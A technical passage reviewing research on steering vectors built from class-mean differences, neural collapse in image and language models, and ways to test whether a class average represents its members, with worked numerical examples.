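Braun also divided the length of each difference by the length of the steering vector. This ratio was centered near 2 for the most steerable datasets and averaged more than 4 for the least steerable. If the differences within a dataset are about equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable. Their average pairwise cosine is then about 0.25 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.06 in the least steerable. So even in the most steerable datasets, the steering vector's squared length is only about a quarter of the differences'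 average squared length. The invented example with the letters has a ratio of 4.1, close to that of the least steerable datasets.

The lengths of the differences were less informative. Differences tended to be longer in the more steerable datasets, but when Braun divided each length by its dataset's average, the distributions looked much alike, with a single peak and a similar spread. He concludes that steering fails mainly because the differences point in different directions, rather than because different prompts need very different steering strengths.

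His second predictor is separation along the line through the two class averages. He projected every activation onto this line and computed

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½ · (σ₊² + σ₋²))

where the averages and variances are those of the projected values. A higher d′ also went with larger effects and fewer reversals. If the model's answer depended only on which side of the midpoint an activation fell, the reason would be easy to see. With bell-shaped spreads and d′ = 4, adding the steering vector once would raise the share of negative activations beyond the midpoint from 2 to 98 percent. With d′ = 1, the share would rise only from 31 to 69 percent.

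Braun extends this finding to directions from two trained classifiers, but that evidence is weaker. He trained the classifiers on 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each, then measured separation on the same activations. With so many more dimensions than points, a linear boundary can almost always separate the two groups, even if the labels are random. The d′ values for one classifier, linear discriminant analysis, also did not correlate significantly with those along the line between the averages.

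### High agreement about the wrong thing

Braun compared seven types of prompt for computing the vectors, built from different combinations of a filled-in answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.86, but they were about equally effective on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

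Instructions and examples in the prompts made the differences agree much more closely. In the dataset ranked 34th of 36, vectors from small subsets had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 with the full vector when the prompts contained only the question and an answer letter. The average was 0.99 when an instruction replaced the letter. Yet these prompts did not clearly improve steering.

One likely reason is that the same pair of instructions preceded every question in a dataset. Every difference vector then contains the same contrast between "answer as someone who loves music" and "answer as someone who has no interest in music", along with any other differences between the two texts. High agreement shows that the pairs share something, which may be the wording of the instructions. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because researchers who balance the answer letters deliberately introduce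 opposing components. Agreement is therefore most useful for comparing datasets with the same prompt format, which is how Braun used it.

The comparison of prompt types used only multiple-choice test questions, which may have favoured vectors computed from answer letters. Braun also notes that his results are correlations. A consistent linear representation of the behaviour in the model could cause both agreement and successful steering, and he knows of no experiment that could currently control that representation directly.

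### Tests on newer models

The experiments used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and had it choose between two letters, which is much simpler than writing a long answer. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) note both limits in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper on the same experiments. They expect the results to carry over to other methods that add a constant vector, but are unsure about methods that transform activations more flexibly.

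Later work supports the part about separation. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports that simple measures of separation correlate strongly with steerability in diverse settings, even after controlling for layer and dataset. In a synthetic experiment where the true direction of each feature was known, better separation went with a smaller angle between the computed and true directions. Separation therefore seems to indicate whether the vector points the right way.

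*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a different predictor, linear accessibility, which reflects how a concept is organized in the model's output space. Its rank correlation with the strongest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Accessibility in Gemma-2-2B predicted the effect in Llama-8B almost as well, with a correlation of 0.88. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that the same behaviours tend to be steerable in different models, and it means researchers can screen concepts on a small model first. However, these are all small open models, and a correlation across concepts doesn't show how many individual prompts move the wrong way.

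*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, across 50 behaviours, larger activation differences between positive and negative examples were not associated with better steering. This is a good reason not to judge a steering vector by its length alone. The finding seems to contradict the results above, but a large difference does not guarantee good separation, because the spread can be even larger. The paper also measured success by how strongly the steered answers expressed the trait, rather than by the change from unsteered answers, so a trait the model already shows could score well even if the vector did almost nothing.

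### Why a stable vector can fit its members badly

If new examples give nearly the same steering vector, this shows only that the average is precise, as with any class average.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study this precision for a related vector. A concept activation vector is the direction that separates examples of a concept, such as striped patterns, from random examples. Researchers usually have few concept examples, about 50 in one popular collection, but can draw as many random examples as they like. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their main theorem covers logistic regression, a linear classifier, and they prove corresponding results for other methods, including the difference of means. Their experiments on images, text, tables and multimodal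 data matched the theory.

The theorem holds for the difference of means because the average of the concept examples stays fixed while the error in the average of the random examples shrinks in the usual way as their number, N, grows. It therefore covers only the error from the random examples. With 50 concept examples, any peculiarity of those 50 remains in the vector however large N becomes.

The mean difference is also more stable when the individual differences point in similar directions. Suppose the differences have length 1 and an average pairwise cosine of c across the whole population. The cosine between the mean difference over n pairs and the true mean is then roughly √(c / (c + (1 − c)/n)). The table applies this formula to the two values of c that Braun's length ratios suggest.

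| | c = 0.25 | c = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between one pair's difference and the true mean | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Cosine between a vector from 10 pairs and the true mean | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Cosine between a vector from 100 pairs and the true mean | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Cosine between a vector from 1,000 pairs and the true mean | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With enough pairs, both vectors become stable, but the first row stays the same. The vector in the second column hardly changes from one sample to the next, yet it is still about 76 degrees from a typical difference.

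In Braun's measurements, vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs for most datasets, and the vectors for more steerable datasets settled faster. How quickly a vector settles is therefore more informative than whether it eventually settles.

Results computed from a stable vector can also be unstable. Researchers often use a concept activation vector to compute the share of a class's images for which a small step along the vector would raise the class's score. Wenkmann and Garreau show that this share may keep varying even as the vector's variance shrinks. If the step barely changes the score for many images, a tiny change in the vector can turn increases into decreases, or the reverse. They show that averaging the shares over several runs reduces this variation. For a difference of means, splitting the random examples equally among several runs doesn't make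 the vector itself more stable than using them all at once, because the average of the runs' vectors equals the vector computed from all the examples together.

### Why researchers still use the plain difference

The difference of means takes little compute and has no settings to tune. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a measurement that it is on average 46 times faster than the usual way of training a concept vector, and another group's report that it produces better vectors. Tan and colleagues found no indication in the literature that other ways of combining the differences did better. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of a particle-physics network, describes the difference of means as the most common way to build a steering vector in language models and a strong baseline. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) cites evidence that such vectors still work in models with weights compressed to eight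 or four bits, if researchers recompute them at each precision.

The vectors can also affect a model's answers to questions other than those used to compute them. According to Braun, the work that introduced contrastive activation addition found that subtracting a sycophancy vector slightly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Adding or subtracting a vector is an intervention, so such results are evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour and doesn't merely correlate with it.

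There is also a mathematical reason to prefer the plain difference for steering. Suppose a linear classifier scores an activation a as w · a plus a constant, and is judged by a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every member's score with the average score of its class never raises the loss. If the class average μ⁺ scored no higher than μ⁻, the classifier could therefore do no better than a constant guess. So every linear classifier that beats a constant guess scores μ⁺ higher than μ⁻, and gives an activation a higher score after μ⁺ − μ⁻ is added to it.

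This guarantee is useful because researchers seldom know which direction the later layers use. Adding the difference of means to an activation raises every informative linear score, and only positive multiples of that difference also do so. The same argument applies to concept erasure, which tries to remove a concept from activations. Once two classes have the same average, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under such a loss. These results don't extend to non-linear readouts, such as the later layers of a language model.

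### Filtering responses before averaging

All of this assumes that the examples show what their labels claim. In the multiple-choice datasets, the researcher supplies the answer, so the label is usually right. When a model writes its own responses, some of those meant to show a trait won't show it. Suppose this is true of a share q of the positive set, while a share r of the negative set shows the trait anyway. If the mislabelled responses are otherwise typical of the class they really belong to, the difference of means becomes

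(1 − q − r) · (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

With q = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the vector keeps its direction but loses 30 percent of its length, which a higher strength can make up for. Errors are more harmful when the failed responses all share some other feature, such as beginning with an apology or switching to a list format, because that feature enters the vector. Checking each response and averaging only those that fit their label prevents this. Anthropic researchers filtered responses this way in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for a model's character traits.

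However, filtering changes what the average represents. If the judge keeps only the most flattering responses as examples of sycophancy, the vector represents extreme sycophancy and anything that tends to come with it. If the trait takes several forms, filtering can make the differences consistent only if it removes all but one form.

### Correcting for the spread within classes

The difference of means ignores how the members of each class spread around their average. Linear discriminant analysis takes this into account. It looks for the weights w that maximize

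J(w) = (w · δ)² / (wᵀ Σ w)

where δ is μ⁺ − μ⁻ and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies within the classes and how the activations vary together. The numerator is the squared distance between the average scores, and the denominator is the variance of the scores within the classes. The maximum is at w = Σ⁻¹ δ, or any multiple of it. Activations with a wide spread therefore receive less weight.

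Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the mean activation of each differs by 2 between the classes. Within each class, the two activations vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 for the first neuron and 4 for the second.

| | Difference of means | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (2, 2) | (8, 0.125) |
| d′ along this direction | 0.99 | 4.03 |
| Chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one | 76% | 99.8% |

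The gain comes from almost ignoring the noisy neuron. Sadeghi and Becker point out that no other score separates the classes better if both are Gaussian with the same covariance. In that case, logistic regression finds the same direction, given enough data.

A direction that classifies better doesn't necessarily steer better. The averages in the example differ in both neurons, but adding the corrected direction changes almost only the first. If the later layers compute a score with the weights (−0.5, 1), adding the difference of means raises the score by 1, whereas adding the corrected direction lowers it by almost 4. The guarantee for the difference of means doesn't apply to the corrected direction because the correction optimizes for detecting a concept, while steering depends on how the model uses it.

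Estimating the covariance is also difficult. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries, but 250 pairs supply only 500 activation vectors, so the estimated matrix has no inverse. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a constant to each diagonal entry. This treats every direction as if it had some extra variance. As the constant grows, the corrected direction turns back towards the difference of means. Researchers who choose a constant are therefore choosing a point between the two methods, even if they think of it only as a numerical fix.

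Researchers have applied the correction to steering as well as classification. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) uses it to build a vector that separates true from false chains of reasoning. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a related method by steering an image generator towards the kuvasz, a white dog breed. A classifier recognized 6.2 percent of the images as the breed when the steering vector was the class average minus the overall average, and 30.5 percent when it was a learned direction. In a simplified model with two bell curves, the learned direction also weights the difference of means by the covariance.

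The images from the plain difference mostly showed a dog standing in profile, as we would expect if a common pose had dominated the class average. A minority of examples can dominate an average if they are similar enough to one another. The comparison covers only one breed in an image model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other classes or to language models.

### Using more than one direction

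Correcting for covariance still produces the same direction for every input. In the example with the letters, half the differences were (4, 1) and half were (−4, 1), so no single vector can fit both. Adding their mean leaves every activation at a squared distance of 16 from where it should be.

Squaring the differences before averaging them avoids the cancellation. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* looks for the direction in which the average squared response is large for one set of inputs and small for another. In the letter example, squaring would reveal the strong first neuron. Squaring also removes the sign, so the researcher learns that the differences along this direction are large but not which way to push a particular input.

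Several recent methods adapt the steering to the input. *One Vector or Many?* describes CHaRS, which clusters the activations in each set and then uses optimal transport, which matches two distributions with the least total movement, to link the clusters without the concept to those with it. Each link gives a displacement, and CHaRS moves an activation by a mixture of these displacements, with more weight on the clusters nearest to it. *IDEEA* (2026) also matches clusters of positive and negative activations and chooses a direction for each input. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) makes the steering depend on the context.

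Such methods can help only if the right displacement can be predicted from the activation before steering. In the letter example, choosing the right displacement would reduce the squared distance from 16 to 0, but choosing the wrong one would raise it to 64. Picking a cluster therefore beats the ordinary steering vector only if the choice is wrong less than a quarter of the time. A mixture is less risky because, when both clusters receive equal weight, it moves the activation by (0, 1), the ordinary steering vector.

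More flexible methods have to estimate more from the same examples. Braun describes a trade-off in which a single constant vector may be too simple for the behaviour, while a flexible method may fit its examples well but fail on new ones. A better fit can also be misleading. The two clusters in the example differ only in the letter, so a method that learns both displacements would mostly push the model towards "A" or "B". It could score well on a multiple-choice test but have little effect on what the model writes elsewhere.

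## How training changes the spread within a class

The spread of a class's activations around their average changes during training and differs between layers, so the average can represent the class almost exactly in one layer and poorly in another. Image classifiers are the best-studied case. Late in training, their last-layer activations for each class cluster so tightly that the average can represent nearly all of them, at least for training images.

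### Neural collapse

A classifier can keep learning after it labels every training image correctly, because the loss that training minimizes keeps falling as the network assigns higher probability to the correct labels. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this phase in 480 networks, using three network designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven image collections, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. Most of the networks went through their training images 350 times.

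As training continued, the activations of each class in the last hidden layer gathered around their class average. Papyan and colleagues named this process neural collapse. The network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations in this layer. The spread within each class kept shrinking well after the training errors had disappeared.

Training also moved the class averages towards equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, measured after subtracting the overall average, as in a neuron activation profile. With C classes, the cosine similarity of every pair approached −1/(C − 1), which is −0.11 for ten classes. The network's decisions, even on test images, also came to match the rule of choosing the class with the nearest average.

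*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) describes a simplified model that explains the collapse. The model treats the last-layer activations of each training image as free variables, which training can set to any value. It ignores what the images show and uses only their labels, so the same vector is best for any two images with the same label. But a real network has to compute both vectors from pixels with the same weights, which may be hard if one image shows a storefront and the other a row of apples.

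### Measuring the collapse

Papyan and colleagues measure the spread within classes relative to the distances between class averages:

collapse measure = tr(W · B⁺) / C

W is the within-class covariance matrix, B is the covariance matrix of the class averages, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. B has no ordinary inverse in most layers, because the averages of C classes can differ in at most C − 1 directions. The pseudo-inverse B⁺ inverts B along those directions and is zero along all others.

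Suppose a layer has two neurons and each of two classes has two members:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class P, member 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Class P, member 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Class Q, member 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Class Q, member 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of P | 4 | 2 |
| Average of Q | 0 | 2 |

Every member deviates from its class average by (1, 2) or (−1, −2), so W has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The class averages deviate from the overall average, (2, 2), by (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so B has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), and B⁺ has the rows (¼, 0) and (0, 0). The trace of W · B⁺ is ¼, and dividing it by the number of classes, two, gives 0.125. If training shrank every member's deviation to a tenth of its size and left the class averages in place, the measure would fall to 0.00125.

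Neuron 2 accounts for most of the within-class variance but doesn't affect the result, because the class averages don't differ on that neuron. This is reasonable for a measure of class separation, since spread in such directions does little to hinder separation. But it means a value near zero doesn't prove that the members of a class are close together. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes and 512 neurons in its last layer, the measure covers at most nine of the 512 dimensions.

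*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses a simpler ratio, the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance. This ratio includes variance in every direction and equals 5/4 = 1.25 for the four points above. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) compares classes in pairs. It divides the average variance of the two classes by the squared distance between their averages, then divides by that squared distance again to give more weight to pairs that are hard to tell apart.

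| Measure | Four points above | After doubling every activation |
|---|---|---|
| Papyan and colleagues | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Hui and colleagues | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Wu and Papyan | 0.020 | 0.005 |

Values from different papers are therefore not comparable. Papyan and colleagues plotted their measure on a logarithmic scale for all 21 combinations of network design and image dataset, and it fell as training went on. They don't give a value below which a class counts as collapsed.

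### Earlier layers

Most measurements of neural collapse cover only the last layer. In a small test of the other layers, Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 1,000 handwritten digits and tracked the variance ratio in each layer. The last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, the middle layer later and less, and the first layer least.

They call this pattern cascading collapse and describe the evidence as preliminary. One small network can't show how the spread changes over dozens of layers, or whether longer training would have let the early layers catch up. Still, one would expect this order, because the loss acts directly on the last layer, while an earlier layer can leave the members of a class far apart as long as later layers bring them together.

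### New images

A class average can match the activations for training images almost exactly but match those for new images much less well. Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image collections until the loss was close to zero. The spread within classes on test images never became negligible and stayed well above the spread on training images. Even the training spread didn't always approach zero, for example on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

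The spread within a class can also change in opposite directions on training and test images. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the spread fell on test images but rose on training images. They point out that the training spread might have vanished in every case if they had trained for longer.

Researchers disagree about whether collapse reaches test images at all. In AIhub's 2022 interview *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks*, researchers who study neural collapse report seeing it on test data, but at a much slower rate. Yang and colleagues cite work by Galanti and colleagues that found collapse on test images and even on new classes. Hui and colleagues reply that this doesn't meet their definition, which requires the spread to vanish for any fixed number of training images, however small. *Representations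 and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* is sceptical, on the grounds that neither deep networks nor the visual cortex show such a collapse on inspection.

Part of the dispute is over how small the spread must be to count as collapse. Vignesh Kothapalli's review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), notes that the spread Hui and colleagues measured on test data for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is about the same as the spread on training data for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. One study presents such a value as a failure to collapse, while another presents a similar value as an example of collapse. For someone using a class average, the size of the spread matters more than whether it is called collapse.

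Collapse on the training images doesn't show that the members of a class have anything in common. Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two halves with different labels and trained networks on the resulting 20 classes. Early in training, the activations formed ten clusters, one for each original class. Later they moved towards 20 clusters, although nothing in the images distinguishes the two halves of a class. The network must have memorized which image had which label, so the averages of the two halves would describe the training images well but would be useless for describing a new photograph of a dog.

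### Subclasses under a coarse label

Yang and colleagues also did the reverse, merging the ten classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until the last layer showed neural collapse by the usual measure. If all the images in a pair had ended up at exactly the same point, no classifier could have told airplanes from dogs, and accuracy on the original ten classes could not have exceeded 50 percent.

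To test how well the activations still distinguished the original classes, the researchers reduced them to two dimensions and split each merged class into two clusters with k-means. They then trained a linear classifier on the full activations, with the clusters as labels. It reached over 93 percent accuracy on the original classes of the CIFAR-10 test set, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The researchers did use some outside knowledge when they chose two clusters per label and matched the clusters to the original classes in whichever way scored highest. But neither choice could have produced 93 percent accuracy from activations that didn't distinguish the classes.

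A class can be nearly collapsed and still have clear subclasses because these properties depend on different scales. Suppose the averages of two merged classes are 10 apart. Within each, the averages of the two original classes are 0.2 apart, and members scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 0.2 gap is tiny compared with 10 but is 20 times the scatter. The average of the merged class lies between the two clusters, with no member exactly there. It works very well for comparing merged classes but can't be used to compare the original classes within one, such as airplanes and dogs.

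The subclasses in the ResNet-18 remained distinct even after 1,000 passes through the training images. Yang and colleagues found distinct subclasses in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and some training settings preserved them better than others.

The similarity of the subclasses also matters. The makers of CIFAR-100 grouped its 100 classes into 20 broader ones by meaning. In a network trained on the 20 labels, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs were mixed with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the network separated them much better. So the coarse labels people actually use are the most likely to leave their subclasses mixed together, because they group similar things.

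This may help explain a less encouraging result from Hui and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10 and saved it at several stages. They then retrained each saved version to recognize the eight kinds of animal and object in the data. The more the activations had collapsed, the less accurate the retrained network was. They found the same pattern with odd and even digits. Hui and colleagues used groups that were closer in meaning than the random pairs of Yang and colleagues, but they also used two labels instead of five and retrained the whole network, so similarity may not be the only reason for the difference.

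If the training labels ignore a group, they don't push its activations toward their average. DINOv3, the image network that Avidan and colleagues studied, learned from photographs without class labels, and its activations for some ImageNet classes spread widely around their averages.

### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, because it predicts which token comes next. Each token in its vocabulary is a class, whose members are all the stretches of text that the token follows. Wu and Papyan looked for neural collapse in language models, although these models lack four conditions that favour it in image classifiers.

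- **Number of classes:** The equal angles of neural collapse need at least C − 1 dimensions. The models had 29,233 classes and at most 1,024 dimensions.
- **Class sizes:** Classes had about 16,000 members on average, but the standard deviation was twice that.
- **Labels:** The same text can have different continuations. More than half the stories in the training data begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three-quarters of them.
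- **Training time:** Language models usually see their training data only a few times, so they never reach the phase in which errors have disappeared.

Ambiguous labels make full collapse impossible, however long the model trains. A model gives identical text identical activations, so when the same text is labeled "comma" in one place and some other token in another, the same vector belongs to both classes. If the two class averages differ, the vector can't equal both, as full collapse would require.

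Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by larger models. Spread, by their measure, decreased with model size and longer training, and widening the layers reduced it more than adding layers. Models with less spread also predicted new text better. This relation was much weaker among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, where spread explained 19 percent of the variation in the loss on new text, with a p-value of 0.0485, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

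The relative spread may have fallen less than reported. The measure falls when all activations grow by the same factor, as in the table above, and the class averages got longer as the models became wider and trained for longer.

These results are weak evidence about the class averages behind steering vectors. Those classes consist of texts that show a behaviour, such as flattery, and next-token training doesn't directly reward a model for bringing their activations together. The averages also usually come from middle layers, while Wu and Papyan measured only the last layer. They mention an earlier finding that the spread of word representations, relative to the distances between classes, increases with depth. This would make sense if each class consists of occurrences of one word, because later layers add more information from the surrounding text to each occurrence. Wu and Papyan's models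 are also tiny by current standards, and none were trained to follow instructions.

### Steadier neurons and better generalization

If spread within a class makes its members harder to recognize, reducing that spread might improve a network. Fu, Du and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Neuron with Steady Response Leads to Better Generalization*. They first measured how much each neuron's activation varied within a class, and found more variation among test examples the network misclassified than among those it classified correctly. This alone is weak evidence for the idea, because unusual examples are both more scattered and harder to classify.

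They then added a penalty for this variation to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ αⱼ · Var(n, j), summing over neurons n and classes j

Cross-entropy is the usual loss of a classifier, Var(n, j) is the variance of neuron n within class j, αⱼ is the share of examples in class j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty summed over a layer's neurons is essentially that layer's within-class variance. Fu and colleagues usually applied it only to the layer with the largest variance.

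| Network and data | Error without penalty | Error with penalty | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-layer network, MNIST | 3.09% | 2.80% | 9% |
| 4-layer network, MNIST | 2.29% | 1.64% | 28% |
| 10-layer network, MNIST | 3.06% | 1.72% | 44% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.22% | 3.74% | 11% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 9.19% | 8.09% | 12% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 7.82% | 6.98% | 11% |

For the ImageNet errors, an answer is right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. The penalty also improved networks' classification of graph nodes by 6 to 9 percent on average.

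The comparison is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the variance themselves. The penalty could still work for a different reason, since a network can also lower the penalty by making all its activations smaller. But ordinary penalties on large weights reduced the error much less, from 2.29 to 2.27 percent in the 4-layer network.

They also found that in ordinary training without the penalty, the within-class variance of a 4-layer network grew over time and was largest in the last layer, at 1,660, compared with 409 and 510 in the two layers before it. This does not necessarily contradict neural collapse, because these are raw variances and neural collapse concerns variance relative to the distance between classes. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can always reduce the loss further by making its scores larger, so activations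 tend to grow. If the averages of two classes move from 4 to 40 apart while the standard deviation within each class rises from 1 to 2, the within-class variance quadruples, but its ratio to the variance between the class averages falls from 0.25 to 0.01.

### Neurons that specialize

*Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, ESANN 2026) reports neurons whose activations became less uniform within a class. The inputs were artificial, with 500 numbers each. Every input contained random noise and one of 30 patterns, each with five active entries. The patterns belonged to two classes, and the network learned only the class labels. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 rectified linear units.

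A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum of its inputs, before the non-linear function sets negative values to zero. In one experiment, the neurons with the most influence on the output started with higher pre-activations for some patterns in a class than for others. During training, those high pre-activations rose further, while those for other patterns of the same class fell. Some neurons ended up separating patterns within a class more strongly than they separated the two classes. The random starting weights determined which patterns each neuron responded to most strongly.

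In the explanation Peiffer and colleagues suggest, noise makes some examples look like the other class, and these difficult examples account for most of the loss once the network gets the easy ones right. Correcting them lowers the neuron's response to the whole class. Patterns that already activate the neuron strongly offset this decrease, because their examples also contribute to the weight changes. Examples with a negative pre-activation contribute nothing, so the neuron's response to weakly activating patterns falls, and other neurons have to detect them. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the non-linear function, used a single hidden neuron, or reduced the noise, and accuracy was then only about 80 percent.

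They also cite earlier work by two of them, in which networks generalized better when their individual neurons separated subclasses more. This is compatible with Fu and colleagues' finding that networks with steadier neurons generalize better. The two findings seem to conflict, but the studies differ in several ways that explain the contrast.

Fu and colleagues exclude zeros when they compute the variance of a rectified neuron. If a neuron outputs 5 for half the class and 0 for the other half, its variance is 0 by their calculation but 6.25 with the zeros included. A neuron that responds to only some of the patterns in a class can therefore have zero variance by their measure.

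The outputs of specialized neurons can also add up to the same value for every pattern in a class. Suppose one neuron outputs 4 for the first pattern of a class and 0 for the second, and another neuron does the opposite. The activations in this layer differ between the two patterns, but a later neuron that sums them outputs 4 for both. In a deep network, a class can therefore activate different specialized neurons in one layer and be collapsed in a later one.

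That can't be the whole explanation, because Peiffer and colleagues' network has only one hidden layer, which is therefore also its last. If this layer collapsed completely, each neuron would have the same activation for every pattern in a class, and any specialization would remain only in negative pre-activations. But Peiffer and colleagues stopped training when the network classified all training examples correctly, which is about when Papyan and colleagues say the late phase begins. It is unknown whether further training would have made the neurons uniform. The task is also artificial, and Peiffer and colleagues leave testing how far the effect carries over to ordinary networks to future work.

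### Choosing the layer and the grouping

The best layer to study is sometimes one with less exact averages. Suppose a speech network has fully collapsed on its training sounds. In its last layer, all the profiles then have the same length and every pair is separated by the same angle, so the profile of "a" is exactly as far from that of "e" as from that of "t". The averages in this layer show which sounds the network has learned to separate, but no longer which sounds resemble each other. An earlier layer is better for studying resemblance, even though its averages fit their members less well.

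Each subclass of a training label needs its own average, such as each kind of animal in a network trained only to separate animals from objects. An earlier layer is again the safer choice for these averages. An earlier stage of training may be safer too, since Yang and colleagues found that the natural groups in the images appear before the groups set by the labels. Neural collapse gives no reason to prefer the last layer for groups unrelated to the training labels, such as the FairFace age bands.

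Researchers should always compute the averages and the spread from inputs that the network did not train on. To compare layers, they should also divide the within-class variance by the between-class variance, because larger activations alone can raise the raw variance from one layer to the next.

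## Testing whether a class average describes its members

Researchers use class averages to describe a typical member, to compare classes, to recognize which class a new input belongs to, and to change a network's behaviour. An average can serve one purpose well and another badly, so each needs different evidence. A description is accurate if most members have the features that stand out in the average. A comparison is reliable if the averages would change little when computed from other members of the same classes. Recognition works if new inputs lie closer to their own class average than to any other, even if they aren't close to it. Whether adding an average to a network's activations changes its behaviour depends on how later layers process it, and researchers can only find out by adding it and observing the output.

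### A class with two kinds of member

A hypothetical example shows what each test can detect. Suppose a layer has three rectified neurons, and a researcher averages their activations over a class of 100 inputs without knowing that the class contains two kinds of input. The researcher compares this class with a second class of 100 inputs.

| | Members | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
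| Mixed class, first kind | 60 | 5 or 7 | 9 or 11 | 0 |
| Mixed class, second kind | 40 | 5 or 7 | 0 | 9 or 11 |
| Comparison class | 100 | 1 or 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the mixed class | | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Average of the comparison class | | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Where the table gives two values for a neuron, half the members have each value, independently of the other neurons. The mixed class has a profile of (2, 3, 2) and a within-class variance of 50. Every member is at least 5.1 from the class average but only 1.4 from the average of its own kind. Of the three neurons, only neuron 1 is a shared feature.

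### Variance, neuron by neuron

Each neuron's variance has a part within classes and a part between them, so a researcher can compute the share that lies between:

between-class share = between-class variance / (between-class variance + within-class variance)

For neuron 1, the between-class variance is 4 and the within-class variance is 1, so 80 percent of the total variance is between classes. The share is 42 percent for neuron 2 and 25 percent for neuron 3. Neuron 1 correctly comes out as the one whose average can be trusted most. The collapse measure from the previous section makes a similar comparison for a whole layer, so it can't show which neurons vary.

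However, a low share doesn't show that a class has two kinds of member. Neuron 2 would have the same share if its activations in the mixed class followed a single bell curve with a standard deviation of about 5. A high share doesn't rule out two kinds either, since even a nearly collapsed class can contain distinct subclasses, as the previous section explained.

The share is also above zero for meaningless classes. If a researcher sorts N inputs into k classes at random, the expected share is (k − 1)/(N − 1). With two classes of 100 inputs each, the expected share is half a percent, but with 50 classes of five it is about 20 percent.

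Quartiles are an alternative to the variance. Dean and Sarkar (2023), in *Fantastic DNN Classifiers and How to Identify them without Data*, plot the range of the middle half of a class's training images for each of 512 neurons, alongside the activations of a prototype, an artificial input adjusted until the network was highly confident of the class. On the most active neurons, the prototype's activations were far above the range for the real images. Plotting a class average in place of the prototype would show where the average departs from most members. The plot can still hide a gap in the middle of the range. For neuron 2, the middle half of the mixed class runs from 0 to 11, which includes the average of 6, although no member has an activation between 0 and 9.

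### How many members activate the neuron

The simplest remedy is to report both a neuron's mean activation and the share of class members in which it is active. In the mixed class, neuron 1 is active in all members, neuron 2 in 60 percent and neuron 3 in 40 percent. Where activations can be negative and zero has no special meaning, a researcher can instead count the members whose activations are on the same side of the overall average as the class average. This would give the same counts for the mixed class.

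Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, show how much a mean can hide. They recorded activations in AlexNet, an early image network, for 721,536 photographs. One measure they tested compares two means:

selectivity = (mean for members − mean for others) / (mean for members + mean for others)

One neuron scored 0.92 out of a maximum of 1 for Monarch butterflies. Its mean activation was 39.2 for Monarchs, so given that score, its mean for everything else must have been about 1.6. But its activations for Monarchs ranged from 0 to 95, and 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs did not activate it at all.

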